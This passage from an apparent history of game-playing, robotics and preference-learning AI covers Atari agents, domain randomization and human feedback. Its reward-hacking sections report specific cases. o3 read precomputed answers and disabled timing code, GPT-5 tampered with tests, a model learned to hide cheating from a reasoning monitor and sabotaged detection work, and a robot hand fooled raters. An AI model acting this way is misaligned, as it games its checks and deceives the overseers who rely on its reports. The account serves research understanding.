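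Games still did better than this explanation alone would predict. Competition mathematics made up 43 per cent of the ordinary material, yet the smaller Qwen model scored higher on the mathematics benchmarks after imitating the larger set of games (45.7) than after imitating the ordinary problems (40.6). Li and colleagues attribute the larger set's advantage over the three old games to new betting and negotiation games that require arithmetic. Variety also helped, raising the average over all 13 benchmarks from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23 when the amount of material was held constant.

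The self-play column has no matching control. Li and colleagues didn't give the models trained on ordinary problems a second stage of reinforcement learning, although mathematics problems with known answers can also supply a reward. The extra 2.4 points could come from playing games or from more training with a reliable reward.

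## Atari and other video games

A chess program starts with the exact position of every piece, but most real tasks don't supply such precise information. In the 2010s many researchers turned to video games, where a program could get the same information as a human player, a screen of coloured dots that changes 60 times a second. The program had to find the objects on the screen itself, and it might receive points only long after the action that earned them.

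Togelius came to video games from robotics. He had planned to build robots that learned from their mistakes, but each robot would have needed thousands of attempts at a task, and each attempt would have taken a few minutes. He also thought that board games exercise a very narrow range of skills. Someone playing Super Mario Bros. has to react quickly, plan a path through the level and predict where the enemies will be.

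### The Arcade Learning Environment

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned the games of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, into a common test for learning programs. Companies had made more than 500 games for it, all meant to challenge people, so researchers couldn't favour their own methods by inventing convenient tests. The console had only 128 bytes of working memory, and a modern computer could run its games at up to 100 times their normal speed.

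The setting was still simplified in many ways. The software read each game's score and passed any change to the program as its reward. A program could practise for as long as its designers liked, start again after every mistake, and save a game and return to exactly the same moment.

Bellemare and colleagues' results show how much programs could gain from saving the game. They compared programs that learned from experience with programs that saved the game, tried out sequences of joystick moves, and went back to choose the best. In the game Asterix, the best learning program scored 987 points, and a tree search like those in Go programs scored 290,700. But the search took about 15 seconds to choose each move in a game that needed twelve moves a second. A robot can't pause the world while it chooses a move, or go back to the moment before a fall.

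The learning programs beat simple baselines, such as pressing buttons at random, in only 40 of 55 games. In Tennis and Double Dunk, a program that did nothing got the best score, because it never lost a point by playing badly. A program could also make a tennis match last forever by never serving, so the software needed a time limit.

### How DQN learned

DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, made Atari the standard test for reinforcement learning. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues first tried it on seven games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). The network takes the last four screens as input, shrunk and converted to grey, and estimates a value, Q, for each joystick action. Q is the total reward the program will collect if it takes that action and then plays as well as it can. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at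 random to explore.

After each action, the program calculates a target for the value it has just used:

y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here *r* is the reward the program received, *s′* is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available there. The factor γ, which was 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose the network gives "left" a value of 10 in Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. The program moves left and earns one point, and the best action on the next screen also has a value of 10. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, so training raises the value of "left" towards 10.9. As in TD-Gammon, the backgammon program, information about a distant reward gradually spreads back to the actions that led to it.

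Neural networks had often become unstable when researchers trained them with reinforcement learning, partly because successive screens are nearly identical and the program's own actions determine which screens it sees. A program that mostly moves left learns mostly about the left side of the screen. DQN therefore kept a replay memory of its last million steps, about 18 hours of play, and trained on random samples from it.

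The other cause was that the network supplied both the estimate and the target. Raising the value of one screen tends to raise the value of the similar screen that follows, which raises the target. DeepMind's improved version of DQN calculated its targets with an older copy of the network, called the target network, and updated this copy only at intervals. This kept the target fixed long enough for the estimate to approach it.

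*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) reported results for a program called DQN on 49 Atari games. DQN beat the best earlier learning programs on 43 of them. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional games tester scores 100, it scored above 75 on 29 games. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks and destroyed many of them. It failed at Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points, so random moves almost never lead to a first reward. *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success on a set of 57 games to 2020, when a program used an additional controller to manage its learning in different games.

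DeepMind used the same algorithm and settings for all 49 Atari games, but trained a new network from scratch for each. The method was general across these games, but a network trained on Breakout had not learned to play Pong. Each network got about 38 days' worth of play, while the human tester practised each game for about two hours.

### What the agents had learned

A network could lose its skill even within the game it was trained on. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2018) trained an agent (a program that acts to earn rewards) to score 302 points at Breakout. They then made small changes to the picture that did not affect how the game worked.

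| Change to the picture | Score without further training | Score with translated screens |
|---|---|---|
| A rectangle in a fixed place | 3 | 362 |
| A square that sometimes moves | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines in the background | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonal lines on the left | 0 | 338 |

Continuing the agent's training on the altered game took at least as long as training a new agent from scratch. Gamrian and Goldberg had more success with a second network that translated each altered screen back into the original game's style. The original agent then played as well as before. The agent still had its skill at moving the paddle, but could use it only when the screen looked almost exactly as it had in training.

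In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues moved the Breakout paddle up by a few pixels. A standard agent then averaged 0.6 points, while their system, which learned cause-and-effect rules, averaged 41 on the same version. But their system received a list of the objects on the screen and their positions instead of the raw picture, so it avoided one of the difficulties that had attracted researchers to Atari.

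Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on modified games, most of them easier than the originals. In Pong, a simple table tennis game, the computer opponent follows the ball up and down. Agents had learned to judge where the ball was from the opponent's position, and they played worse when the opponent stood still. The researchers also had about 130 people play 15 games, each with one variation, and people's scores rose in 13. IMPALA, which coped best among the agents using ordinary screens, lost more than half its performance in ten of the games.

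This comparison is a little unfair to the agents. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) pointed out that a person playing Breakout for the first time already knows how to bounce a ball off a wall. An agent that has seen only one version of one game has had no chance to learn which details matter.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, tested this explanation with Procgen, a set of 16 games with program-generated levels. They trained agents on a limited number of levels and tested them on others. Agents sometimes needed 10,000 training levels before they played new levels as well as familiar ones. In another experiment, the agents met the same levels in the same order every time, roughly as in Atari. They became competent at the first several levels, but a test with levels in random order showed that they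 had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Larger networks coped better with new levels. Much of the narrowness therefore came from how researchers had trained the agents, and more varied training could reduce it, though this took far more levels.

### PPO and OpenAI Five

The learning methods were easier to reuse than the agents. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). A PPO agent has a policy, which gives each possible action a probability. After a batch of play, the algorithm estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the result was than expected. It then makes the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely.

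Using the same batch for several rounds of updates saves a lot of play, but it can change the policy far more than the evidence justifies. PPO limits this by comparing each action's new probability with its old one. If *ρ* is the new probability divided by the old, the algorithm tries to raise the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where "clip" replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. Suppose an action had a probability of 0.50 and an advantage of +1. Raising its probability to 0.60 gives a ratio of 1.2. Raising it to 0.90 gives a ratio of 1.8, but the formula still counts only 1.2, so the algorithm gains nothing by going further. If an action has a negative advantage and an update has mistakenly made it more likely, the formula counts the whole mistake, and the algorithm can correct it.

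On seven simulated robot tasks, PPO averaged 0.82 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Without clipping, it averaged −0.39. On Atari, PPO learned fastest in 30 of 49 games, but ACER, a more complicated method, had the best final score in 28. PPO became popular largely because it was reliable and needed only a few extra lines of code.

OpenAI then used a much larger version of PPO to train OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played the video game Dota 2. In this game, two teams of five play for about 45 minutes, and neither can see everything the other does. The agents learned mainly by self-play, accumulating about 45,000 years of it over ten months. In April 2019 they beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. They then won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 games against the public.

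OpenAI simplified Dota. The agents could use only 17 of more than 100 characters, and they received lists of numbers from the game instead of its screen. Because a win comes too late to be much help in learning, the designers also gave rewards for things like collecting gold and killing opponents. The learning algorithm, PPO, needed surprisingly little change, and researchers later used it to train chatbots from people's preferences.

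### Balloons and plasma

Deep reinforcement learning has also controlled physical equipment. Marc Bellemare, who had helped create the Atari test, worked with Loon, a sister company of Google that provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. A balloon can't steer, but it can rise or sink to find a wind blowing in a useful direction. The team used a descendant of DQN to train a controller in a simulator that added random variations to winds based on past weather records. *Autonomous Navigation of Stratospheric Balloons Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a 39-day experiment over the Pacific in which balloons with the new controller stayed within 50 km of their station 79 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for Loon's previous controller.

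*Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas Through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a network in simulation to control hot plasma inside a nuclear fusion research reactor in Lausanne. The network adjusted 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several shapes and briefly kept two separate plasmas in the reactor at once.

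As with Atari, the engineers had a simulator in which failure did no harm. They also had a measure of success that many other tasks lack, such as the distance to a station or the difference between the plasma's shape and the one they wanted.

### The boat race

In 2016 OpenAI found that even a game's score could be the wrong measure. Clark and Amodei (2016), in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, described an agent they had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for moving along the course. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

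The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its circles to reach them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, and it never finished the race. Its average score was still 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

This is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The learning algorithm worked correctly, but the researchers had rewarded it for scoring points when they wanted it to race.

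The Atari programs that did best at tennis by not playing were an earlier sign of the problem. Mnih and colleagues had mentioned strategies from another laboratory that exploited design flaws in several Atari games. Blüml and colleagues give a more recent example from Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo has to rescue her child. Agents prioritized punching enemies, which also earns points, over the rescue.

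Clark and Amodei thought the boat illustrated a general problem, that it is often impractical to specify exactly what we want a system to do. They suggested having agents learn from demonstrations, using human feedback as well as a score, and training agents on many similar games so that they could infer the usual goal.

### Reward hacking in language models

Nine years later, language models were cheating on programming tasks. When developers train a model to write software, they often reward it for passing automated tests. A model can earn the reward by solving the problem or by interfering with the tests.

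In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described a task in which OpenAI's model o3 had to make a program run faster. The model searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already calculated, and returned it. It also disabled part of the timing system so that its program appeared very fast. METR found reward hacking in 39 of o3's 128 attempts (30 per cent) at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7 per cent of attempts at a larger set of software tasks. METR thought the difference arose partly because o3 could read the scoring program in the research tasks.

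Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating more directly in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. A model could pass only by ignoring the instructions or tampering with the tests, so every pass counted as cheating. On one set of tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76 per cent of the time. This rate is high partly because no honest solution could pass, and it doesn't measure how often GPT-5 cheats on ordinary work.

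*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI caught one of its models cheating on tests during training. The model had discovered two ways to make the tests pass without doing the work, one of which was to end the program before the tests could run. A second model that read the first model's written reasoning detected 95 per cent of these hacks, compared with 60 per cent for a monitor that saw only its actions. But when the researchers penalized the model for reasoning about cheating, it eventually learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

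In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model documents describing possible hacks, then trained it on real programming tasks that they knew could be hacked. The model learned to hack and also behaved badly in other situations. When asked to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Laboratories were still reporting reward hacking in late 2026.

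Developers could have predicted this kind of failure from the boat race. The boat's small network and a large language model have little in common, but developers had trained both to raise a score that only roughly matched what they wanted. That mismatch caused the problem, so the lesson transferred even though the agent and the game were of no further use. The boat race also showed that developers can't detect the fault from a rising score, because the fault is in the score itself.

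But the boat race didn't provide a fix for later systems. Anyone who watched the boat for a minute could see the problem, and a programmer could have fixed it by giving points for progress along the course. Checking thousands of long programming sessions is much harder, and a developer who blocks one trick may leave another open. Human feedback, one of Clark and Amodei's suggestions, became a standard part of training language models, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still cheated after both companies used it.

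The boat-racing agent was also a poor guide to what a language model can represent. It had no concept of a race, so its failure could be put down to simple ignorance of the goal. That can't explain o3's cheating, because when METR asked the model whether its cheating matched what the user had wanted, it answered no ten times out of ten.

Some newer remedies depend on this difference. Monitoring a model's written reasoning requires a model that reasons in words. Inoculation prompting, a method found by MacDiarmid and colleagues, requires one that understands instructions, so nobody could have discovered it with the boat. They added a line to the training instructions saying that hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model still hacked in more than 99 per cent of cases, but its bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

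### Games as benchmarks

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, made an ambitious case for testing AI on games. They started from a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In its mathematical form, this is a sum over all environments of

2^(−K) × V

where V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment and K is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Simple environments therefore count most. Nobody can calculate this sum exactly, so they proposed testing agents on a large random sample of games, with a limit on computing time. They blamed the disappointing results of chess research on the narrowness of a single game.

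Atari provided more variety, but Togelius later objected that researchers knew the games in advance and could tailor their systems to them. He had seen this happen in a car-racing competition. Early entrants used learning to keep the car on the track. Later ones did better with simple handwritten steering rules, and used learning only to memorize the shape of the track. The winning times improved, but researchers learned less about intelligence from the entries. Togelius and others therefore started a competition in which programs must play ten games that their designers have never seen.

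Atari scores were hard to compare because researchers measured them using many different procedures, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. They also recommended "sticky actions", which make the console sometimes repeat the previous joystick move. Without them, the games were so predictable that an agent could do well by memorizing a sequence of moves.

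In *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, Volz and Naujoks (2020) doubted that famous victories such as the one at Dota 2 teach researchers much about methods. Usually only one system can play at that level. It combines many parts and costs too much to test in different versions, so outsiders can't tell which parts mattered. Volz and Naujoks wanted benchmarks to identify the abilities each game requires. They also wanted results to stay about the same when, for example, an object changes colour, a test the Breakout agents would have failed.

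These proposals would make it easier to find out what an agent has learned, but they still measure success by the game's score. In CoastRunners, which OpenAI had included in an internal benchmark for racing games, the boat circling in the lagoon scored higher than the people who finished the race.

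## Robots trained in simulation

A robot controller trained in a simulator can exploit flaws in its physics, much as the boat-racing agent exploited a flaw in its game's scoring. If simulated feet never slip, training may produce a walk that depends on perfect grip, and the robot will fall over on a real floor. Roboticists call the difference between a simulator and the real world the reality gap.

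Researchers train robots in simulators because trial-and-error learning can take millions of attempts. Brooks had criticized work on simulated blocks for leaving out perception, and in 1992 he thought it "a near certainty" that programs that worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones.

### Adding noise to the simulator

In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether adding random noise to a simulation would help controllers developed in it work on a real robot (*Noise and The Reality Gap*). They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across, and built a simulator from careful measurements of its sensors and motors. They then produced controllers by artificial evolution, making random changes to a population of small neural networks and breeding from the ones that scored best.

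The controllers had to avoid obstacles or drive towards a lamp. For each task, the researchers ran evolution five times at each of three noise levels in the simulator: none, the amount they had measured on the real robot, and double that amount. They loaded the resulting controllers into a real Khepera and rated, out of 10, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

| Noise in the simulator | Average match, avoiding obstacles | Average match, seeking the lamp |
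|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The ratings were subjective and each average covers only five controllers, but individual failures show what went wrong. One controller that evolved without noise always turned exactly ninety degrees in simulation, so it could circle the room forever and score well. The real robot's turns varied slightly, so it drifted off this circuit, and it hit things because the controller ignored the sensors on one side.

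Too much noise in the simulator also caused failures, because a controller could come to rely on it. One lamp-seeking controller drove forward only when both of its light sensors gave a strong enough reading. When the robot faced the lamp, both readings were slightly too weak, but the simulator's extra noise regularly pushed them high enough. On the real robot, which had less noise, the controller jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

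*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) recommended changing the simulator between trials as well as adding noise during them. A designer should first decide which few features of the world the task requires. The simulator can model these roughly, with small changes from trial to trial, so that controllers have to tolerate errors in the model. Everything else in the simulator should vary so much that no controller can score consistently by relying on it.

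Jakobi tried this on a T-shaped maze. The Khepera drove down a corridor, passed a light on one side, and had to turn towards that side at the junction. His simulator, about 300 lines of code, could model only endless straight corridors. When the simulated robot reached the end of the first corridor, the program moved it into the middle of a second one, facing the wall, so the robot had a solid wall behind it where a real maze has an opening. Jakobi knew about the error, so he made the sensor readings from that part of the wall high in some trials, low in others and random in others. A controller could succeed reliably only by ignoring those readings.

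One of the evolved controllers turned the correct way in all 60 trials in a real maze, with corridors of three different widths. Evolving it took about four hours on a workstation, compared with more than 17 months of continuous running on a real robot.

### Domain randomization

Researchers working with larger neural networks later adopted much the same idea under the name domain randomization. It works like this:

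1. List the properties that the simulator may have wrong, such as friction, the mass of each part, the delay between a command and the movement, and the colours and lighting in camera images.
2. Choose a range for each property, wide enough to include the true value.
3. Before each training attempt, pick a random value from every range and set up the simulator with those values.
4. Train one policy on all of these simulators.
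5. Load the policy into the real robot. If the ranges were wide enough, the real world is just one more variation.

Training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

J(π) = average over λ of R(π, λ)

where λ is one complete list of simulator settings, drawn at random, and R(π, λ) is the reward the policy earns with those settings. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives a similar formula for vision. It averages a network's error over properties that matter, such as an object's position, and properties that don't, such as its texture. The correct answer never depends on the texture, so the network learns to ignore it.

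Suppose an engineer's best guess is that the floor has a friction of 0.8, but it could be as low as 0.4. Two ways of walking earn these rewards:

| Policy | Friction 0.4 | Friction 0.6 | Friction 0.8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long strides | 10 | 40 | 100 | 50 |
| Short steps | 70 | 75 | 80 | 75 |

Training only at a friction of 0.8 favours long strides, while training on all three floors favours short steps. The short-step policy scores 20 points lower than the long-stride policy if the real floor matches the engineer's guess of 0.8, but 60 points higher if the floor is slippery.

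### Finding objects on a table

*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to vision. The researchers trained networks to locate a simple object, such as a cone or a cube, on a table from a single camera image. Every training image came from a simulator, with no attempt at realism. They gave the table, floor, robot and objects random colours, gradients or checked patterns, moved the lights and the camera, and added up to ten other objects as distractions.

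On 480 real photographs, the networks were wrong by about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. The researchers then connected two of the most accurate networks to a robot arm, which picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, even from cluttered tables.

They also tested which variations mattered. Accuracy fell sharply when training used fewer than 1,000 different textures. When they kept thousands of random colour schemes in training but left out the distracting objects, the error hardly changed on an otherwise empty table, but it rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm on real tables with clutter.

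### The Rubik's cube hand

OpenAI used domain randomization on a much harder problem, solving a Rubik's cube with a humanoid robot hand. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the hand had to turn them without dropping the cube (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, 2019). The hand learned from about 13,000 years of simulated experience using PPO, which OpenAI had also used for Dota 2.

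The team had spent months choosing good ranges by hand for an earlier task, turning a block, so they automated the choice. Training started in a single simulator with settings measured from the real hand. A program then regularly set one property to one end of its current range, such as the largest cube so far, and tested the policy there. It widened the range if the policy did well and narrowed it if the policy did badly. By the end, the simulated cubes were between 4.9 and 6.6 cm wide, and gravity varied from about 60 to 140 per cent of its real strength.

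The researchers gave each policy ten trials on the real hand. Fully scrambling a solved cube, which is as hard as solving a scrambled one, took 43 successful moves, counting face turns and flips of the whole cube.

| Ranges and training | How the system sensed the faces | Average successful moves | Half the sequence completed | Full sequence completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
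| Automatic, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, several months | Sensors inside the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic, several months | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The 20 per cent success rate comes from two successes in ten trials, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 56 per cent. Both successes used a cube with electronic sensors inside it. But the sequence was about as long as any solution needs to be, so most scrambled cubes would have been easier.

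The block task gives a fairer test of the automatic ranges, because two of the policies had the same training time and differed only in their ranges. In simulation, the policy with hand-chosen ranges turned the block correctly 42.5 times in a row on average, slightly more than the 40.5 of the policy with automatic ranges. The order reversed on the real hand, where the policy with automatic ranges averaged 13.3 correct turns in a row and the other averaged 2.7.

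Randomization mattered even more for the vision network. Without it, the network's estimate of the cube's orientation was off by 4 degrees in simulation but by 129 degrees on real images. With it, the error was about 7 degrees in simulation and 8 degrees on real images.

The policy also had a memory, which let it adjust to the cube it was holding. In simulated tests, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds and later ones about 4. When the researchers erased the memory partway through, the policy slowed down again. After the policy had handled a cube for a few seconds, the researchers could tell from its memory, with over 80 per cent accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. A policy that can detect such differences doesn't have to be equally cautious everywhere, which partly avoids the problem in the slippery floor example.

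### Walking

*Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, ETH Zurich, 2019) combined randomization with a better simulator. The robot, ANYmal, has four legs and is about the size of a medium-sized dog. Standard physics described its rigid parts well but not its motors, which contain springs and respond with complicated delays. The robot fell before completing a single step when its controller had been trained with idealized motors, and also when it had been trained with a detailed motor model that the team had spent more than a week adjusting by hand.

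The team then recorded less than four minutes of movement from the real motors and trained a small network to predict the force each one would produce. They put this network into the simulator and trained controllers on 30 versions of the robot with slightly different masses and dimensions. One controller kept the robot walking for five minutes without a failure. Another reached 1.5 metres a second, 25 per cent above the robot's previous record. A third got the robot back on its feet from all nine positions the team tried, including one where it was almost upside down.

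In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues took ANYmal outdoors. Their simulator contained only hard ground, including hills and steps, because simulators could not model mud or snow well. They first trained a "teacher" controller that was given the exact shape of the ground and the forces on each foot. They then trained a "student" to imitate the teacher using only measurements of the robot's own joints and motion. Throughout training, the training program chose ground that was neither too easy nor too hard for the robot's current ability.

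With the student controller, robots walked through mud, snow, thick vegetation and running water without further training. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military research agency, it controlled two robots on four one-hour missions and never failed. It also handled a 10 kg load, 23 per cent of the robot's weight, although the simulator had never included one. The controller probably succeeded outside its training range because it had no cameras. It could detect mud only as a foot that slipped or got stuck, and feet had also slipped and caught on steps in the simulator.

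Later robots became more athletic. In *ANYmal Parkour* (2023), the robot chose among several learned skills to cross an obstacle course, and climbed onto a platform 0.9 metres high. By 2026 researchers were using simulation-trained controllers on a smaller commercial robot, the Unitree Go2, with no further training. *LoComposition* (2026) compares two such controllers, one of which was trained with a penalty for energy use. In the standard simulator, the controller trained without the penalty followed speed commands slightly better, with an error of 0.17 against 0.19. When the researchers added a 20-millisecond delay, its error rose to 0.47, while the other controller's rose only to 0.26.

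Tests on the real robot confirmed the warning. Both controllers crossed flat ground in all five attempts, but the one without the penalty used about twice as much energy. It also failed all five attempts at a harder course with rises of 10 and 20 cm and a ramp, although it had handled more difficult ground than the other controller in simulation. Walking now transfers from simulation well enough that researchers expect it to, but the controller that scores best in one simulator can still perform worse on a real robot.

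### Racing drones

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that learned to race in simulation. The team also used data from real flights to correct for differences between the simulator and the drone. In June 2022 Swift raced human champions through seven gates in a hangar near Zurich. It used only its own camera and motion sensors to work out where it was.

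Swift won 15 of 25 races, according to Digital Trends' *AI drone beats pro drone racers at their own game*. NEDO, a Japanese research agency, reports that Swift's best lap was half a second faster than the best human lap. But people adapted better when conditions changed, and Swift failed in conditions such as a room much brighter than the one in training. The result is therefore strong evidence that simulated training transferred to one real track, but much weaker evidence that it would work for drones flying in unfamiliar buildings.

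### Why hands are harder than legs

Most of the machinery that is hard to simulate in walking is part of the robot itself, so engineers can measure its legs and motors once and use the results wherever it walks. The ground varies, but the robot only needs enough support to take the next step, and it can often recover from a bad one. A robot hand has to move objects into particular positions, and each new object has its own shape, weight, friction and flexibility.

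Even a familiar object can be very hard to simulate. A Rubik's cube has 26 outer pieces that press and rub against each other, and the whole cube bends slightly. A face that is a little out of line may snap back into place or jam its neighbours. When OpenAI's researchers first simulated the pieces with perfectly sharp edges, the cube jammed too easily, and they had to trim the edges by 1.4 mm. They concluded that they could not simulate the cube accurately and relied on randomization instead. The robot's fingers also hide the object from the cameras just when its position matters most for control.

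Many developers of general-purpose manipulation robots have relied on real data. In 2025 Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics were trained on large collections of demonstrations, many recorded while people operated real robots by remote control. Collecting this data is expensive, but developers don't have to simulate every shirt and food container that a household robot might pick up.

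### Testing on the real robot

Training in simulation transferred to real robots, unlike work in many earlier simplified settings, partly because the designers allowed for what they didn't know about the real world. Winograd had given SHRDLU a complete and correct description of its table. Jakobi, by contrast, knew that his simulated junction was inaccurate, so he made it vary unpredictably. The OpenAI team didn't know the cube's exact friction, so they trained with a wide range of values.

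The researchers could also find out quickly whether the training had transferred to a real robot. *Hypothesis Testing for Complex Agents*, by Bryson, Lowe and Stein, describes one of the standard arguments against simulations: researchers who build their own control both the problem and the solution, and can easily deceive themselves. A real robot is a good check because it can fall over or drop the cube even when its designers expect it to succeed. The paper adds that robots are expensive to run and that reliable comparisons need many trials. That expense is why so many of the results above rest on only five or ten trials.

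A policy that transfers successfully once can fail later because the real system changes. An earlier OpenAI policy turned the block 18.8 times in a row on average. When the team tested the same policy again after modifying the hand and its surroundings, the average fell to 4.0. Hwangbo's controllers, however, still worked after three months of wear and some changes of parts.

Randomization covers only the properties that someone thought to vary. OpenAI's program could set how widely to vary the cube's size, but people chose which properties to vary. Tobin's team showed that leaving out clutter hurt performance, and bright light caused similar problems for Swift. Sometimes a controller happens to work in conditions the simulation left out, as ANYmal's did in mud, but its designers could confirm this only by testing the robot there.

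Wider ranges can't make up for a missing sense, either. Lee and colleagues warn that their robot will walk off a cliff if told to. Adding cliffs to the simulator wouldn't have helped, because the controller had no way to detect one until a foot was over the edge.

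## Learning from human preferences, from Atari to chatbots

People have to judge whether a robot has tidied a room properly or a chatbot has given good advice, because no sensor can measure it. But reinforcement learning takes far more attempts than anyone could watch. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind addressed this by training a neural network to predict people's judgements and using its predictions as the reward. They developed the method on Atari games and simulated robots, and it later became a standard part of training chatbots.

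### Comparing clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes how the method works:

1. The agent acts, and the program cuts clips of one or two seconds from its behaviour.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give clips scores that fit the person's choices.
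4. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to earn high scores from the reward model.

The steps run at the same time, so the person sees new kinds of behaviour as the agent improves. The reward model turns its scores for clips *a* and *b* into a prediction of what the person will choose:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

where r(a) is the total reward it gives to clip *a*. If r(a) is 3 and r(b) is 2, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73 per cent. If the person then chooses *b*, training moves the two scores closer together. Chess ratings convert a difference in points into a chance of winning in much the same way. The researchers also assumed that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people occasionally make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. This lowers the 73 per cent to 71.

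The tasks already had a score, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to check what it had learned. In some robot tasks, they also removed the standard rule that ends an attempt when the robot falls, because that rule could teach an agent to stay upright without any help from people.

### How much feedback the agents needed

| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true score |
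| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Learned most games, and matched or beat training on the score in some |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned |
| Keeping level with other cars in the racing game Enduro | About 1,300 | Worked much of the time, but changes in the background confused the agent |

Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, so the robot tasks and games needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The last three tasks had no score. OpenAI's post about the experiments, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand. That reward worked, but the robot moved less elegantly than when it learned from less than an hour of comparisons.

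Christiano and colleagues repeated the experiments with a synthetic rater, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. On the robot tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. On most of the Atari games, human feedback worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse. The agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

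But human raters sometimes helped more than the synthetic one. In Enduro, an agent that moves at random rarely overtakes anyone, so it seldom earns points to learn from. The human raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent learned faster than one trained on the score. The synthetic rater couldn't have helped in this way, because its ratings depended only on the score.

The timing of the feedback mattered too. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal, and nobody was comparing later clips, which would have revealed the problem.

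### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI described a different kind of failure in the same post. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The raters preferred these clips, the reward model correctly predicted that they would, and the agent learned to produce more of them.

More feedback had helped in Pong, but here it would have made things worse, because the raters would have kept approving the trick. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture so that raters could judge depth. This was easy because the researchers knew where the hand actually was and what the raters were failing to see.

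### From Atari to InstructGPT

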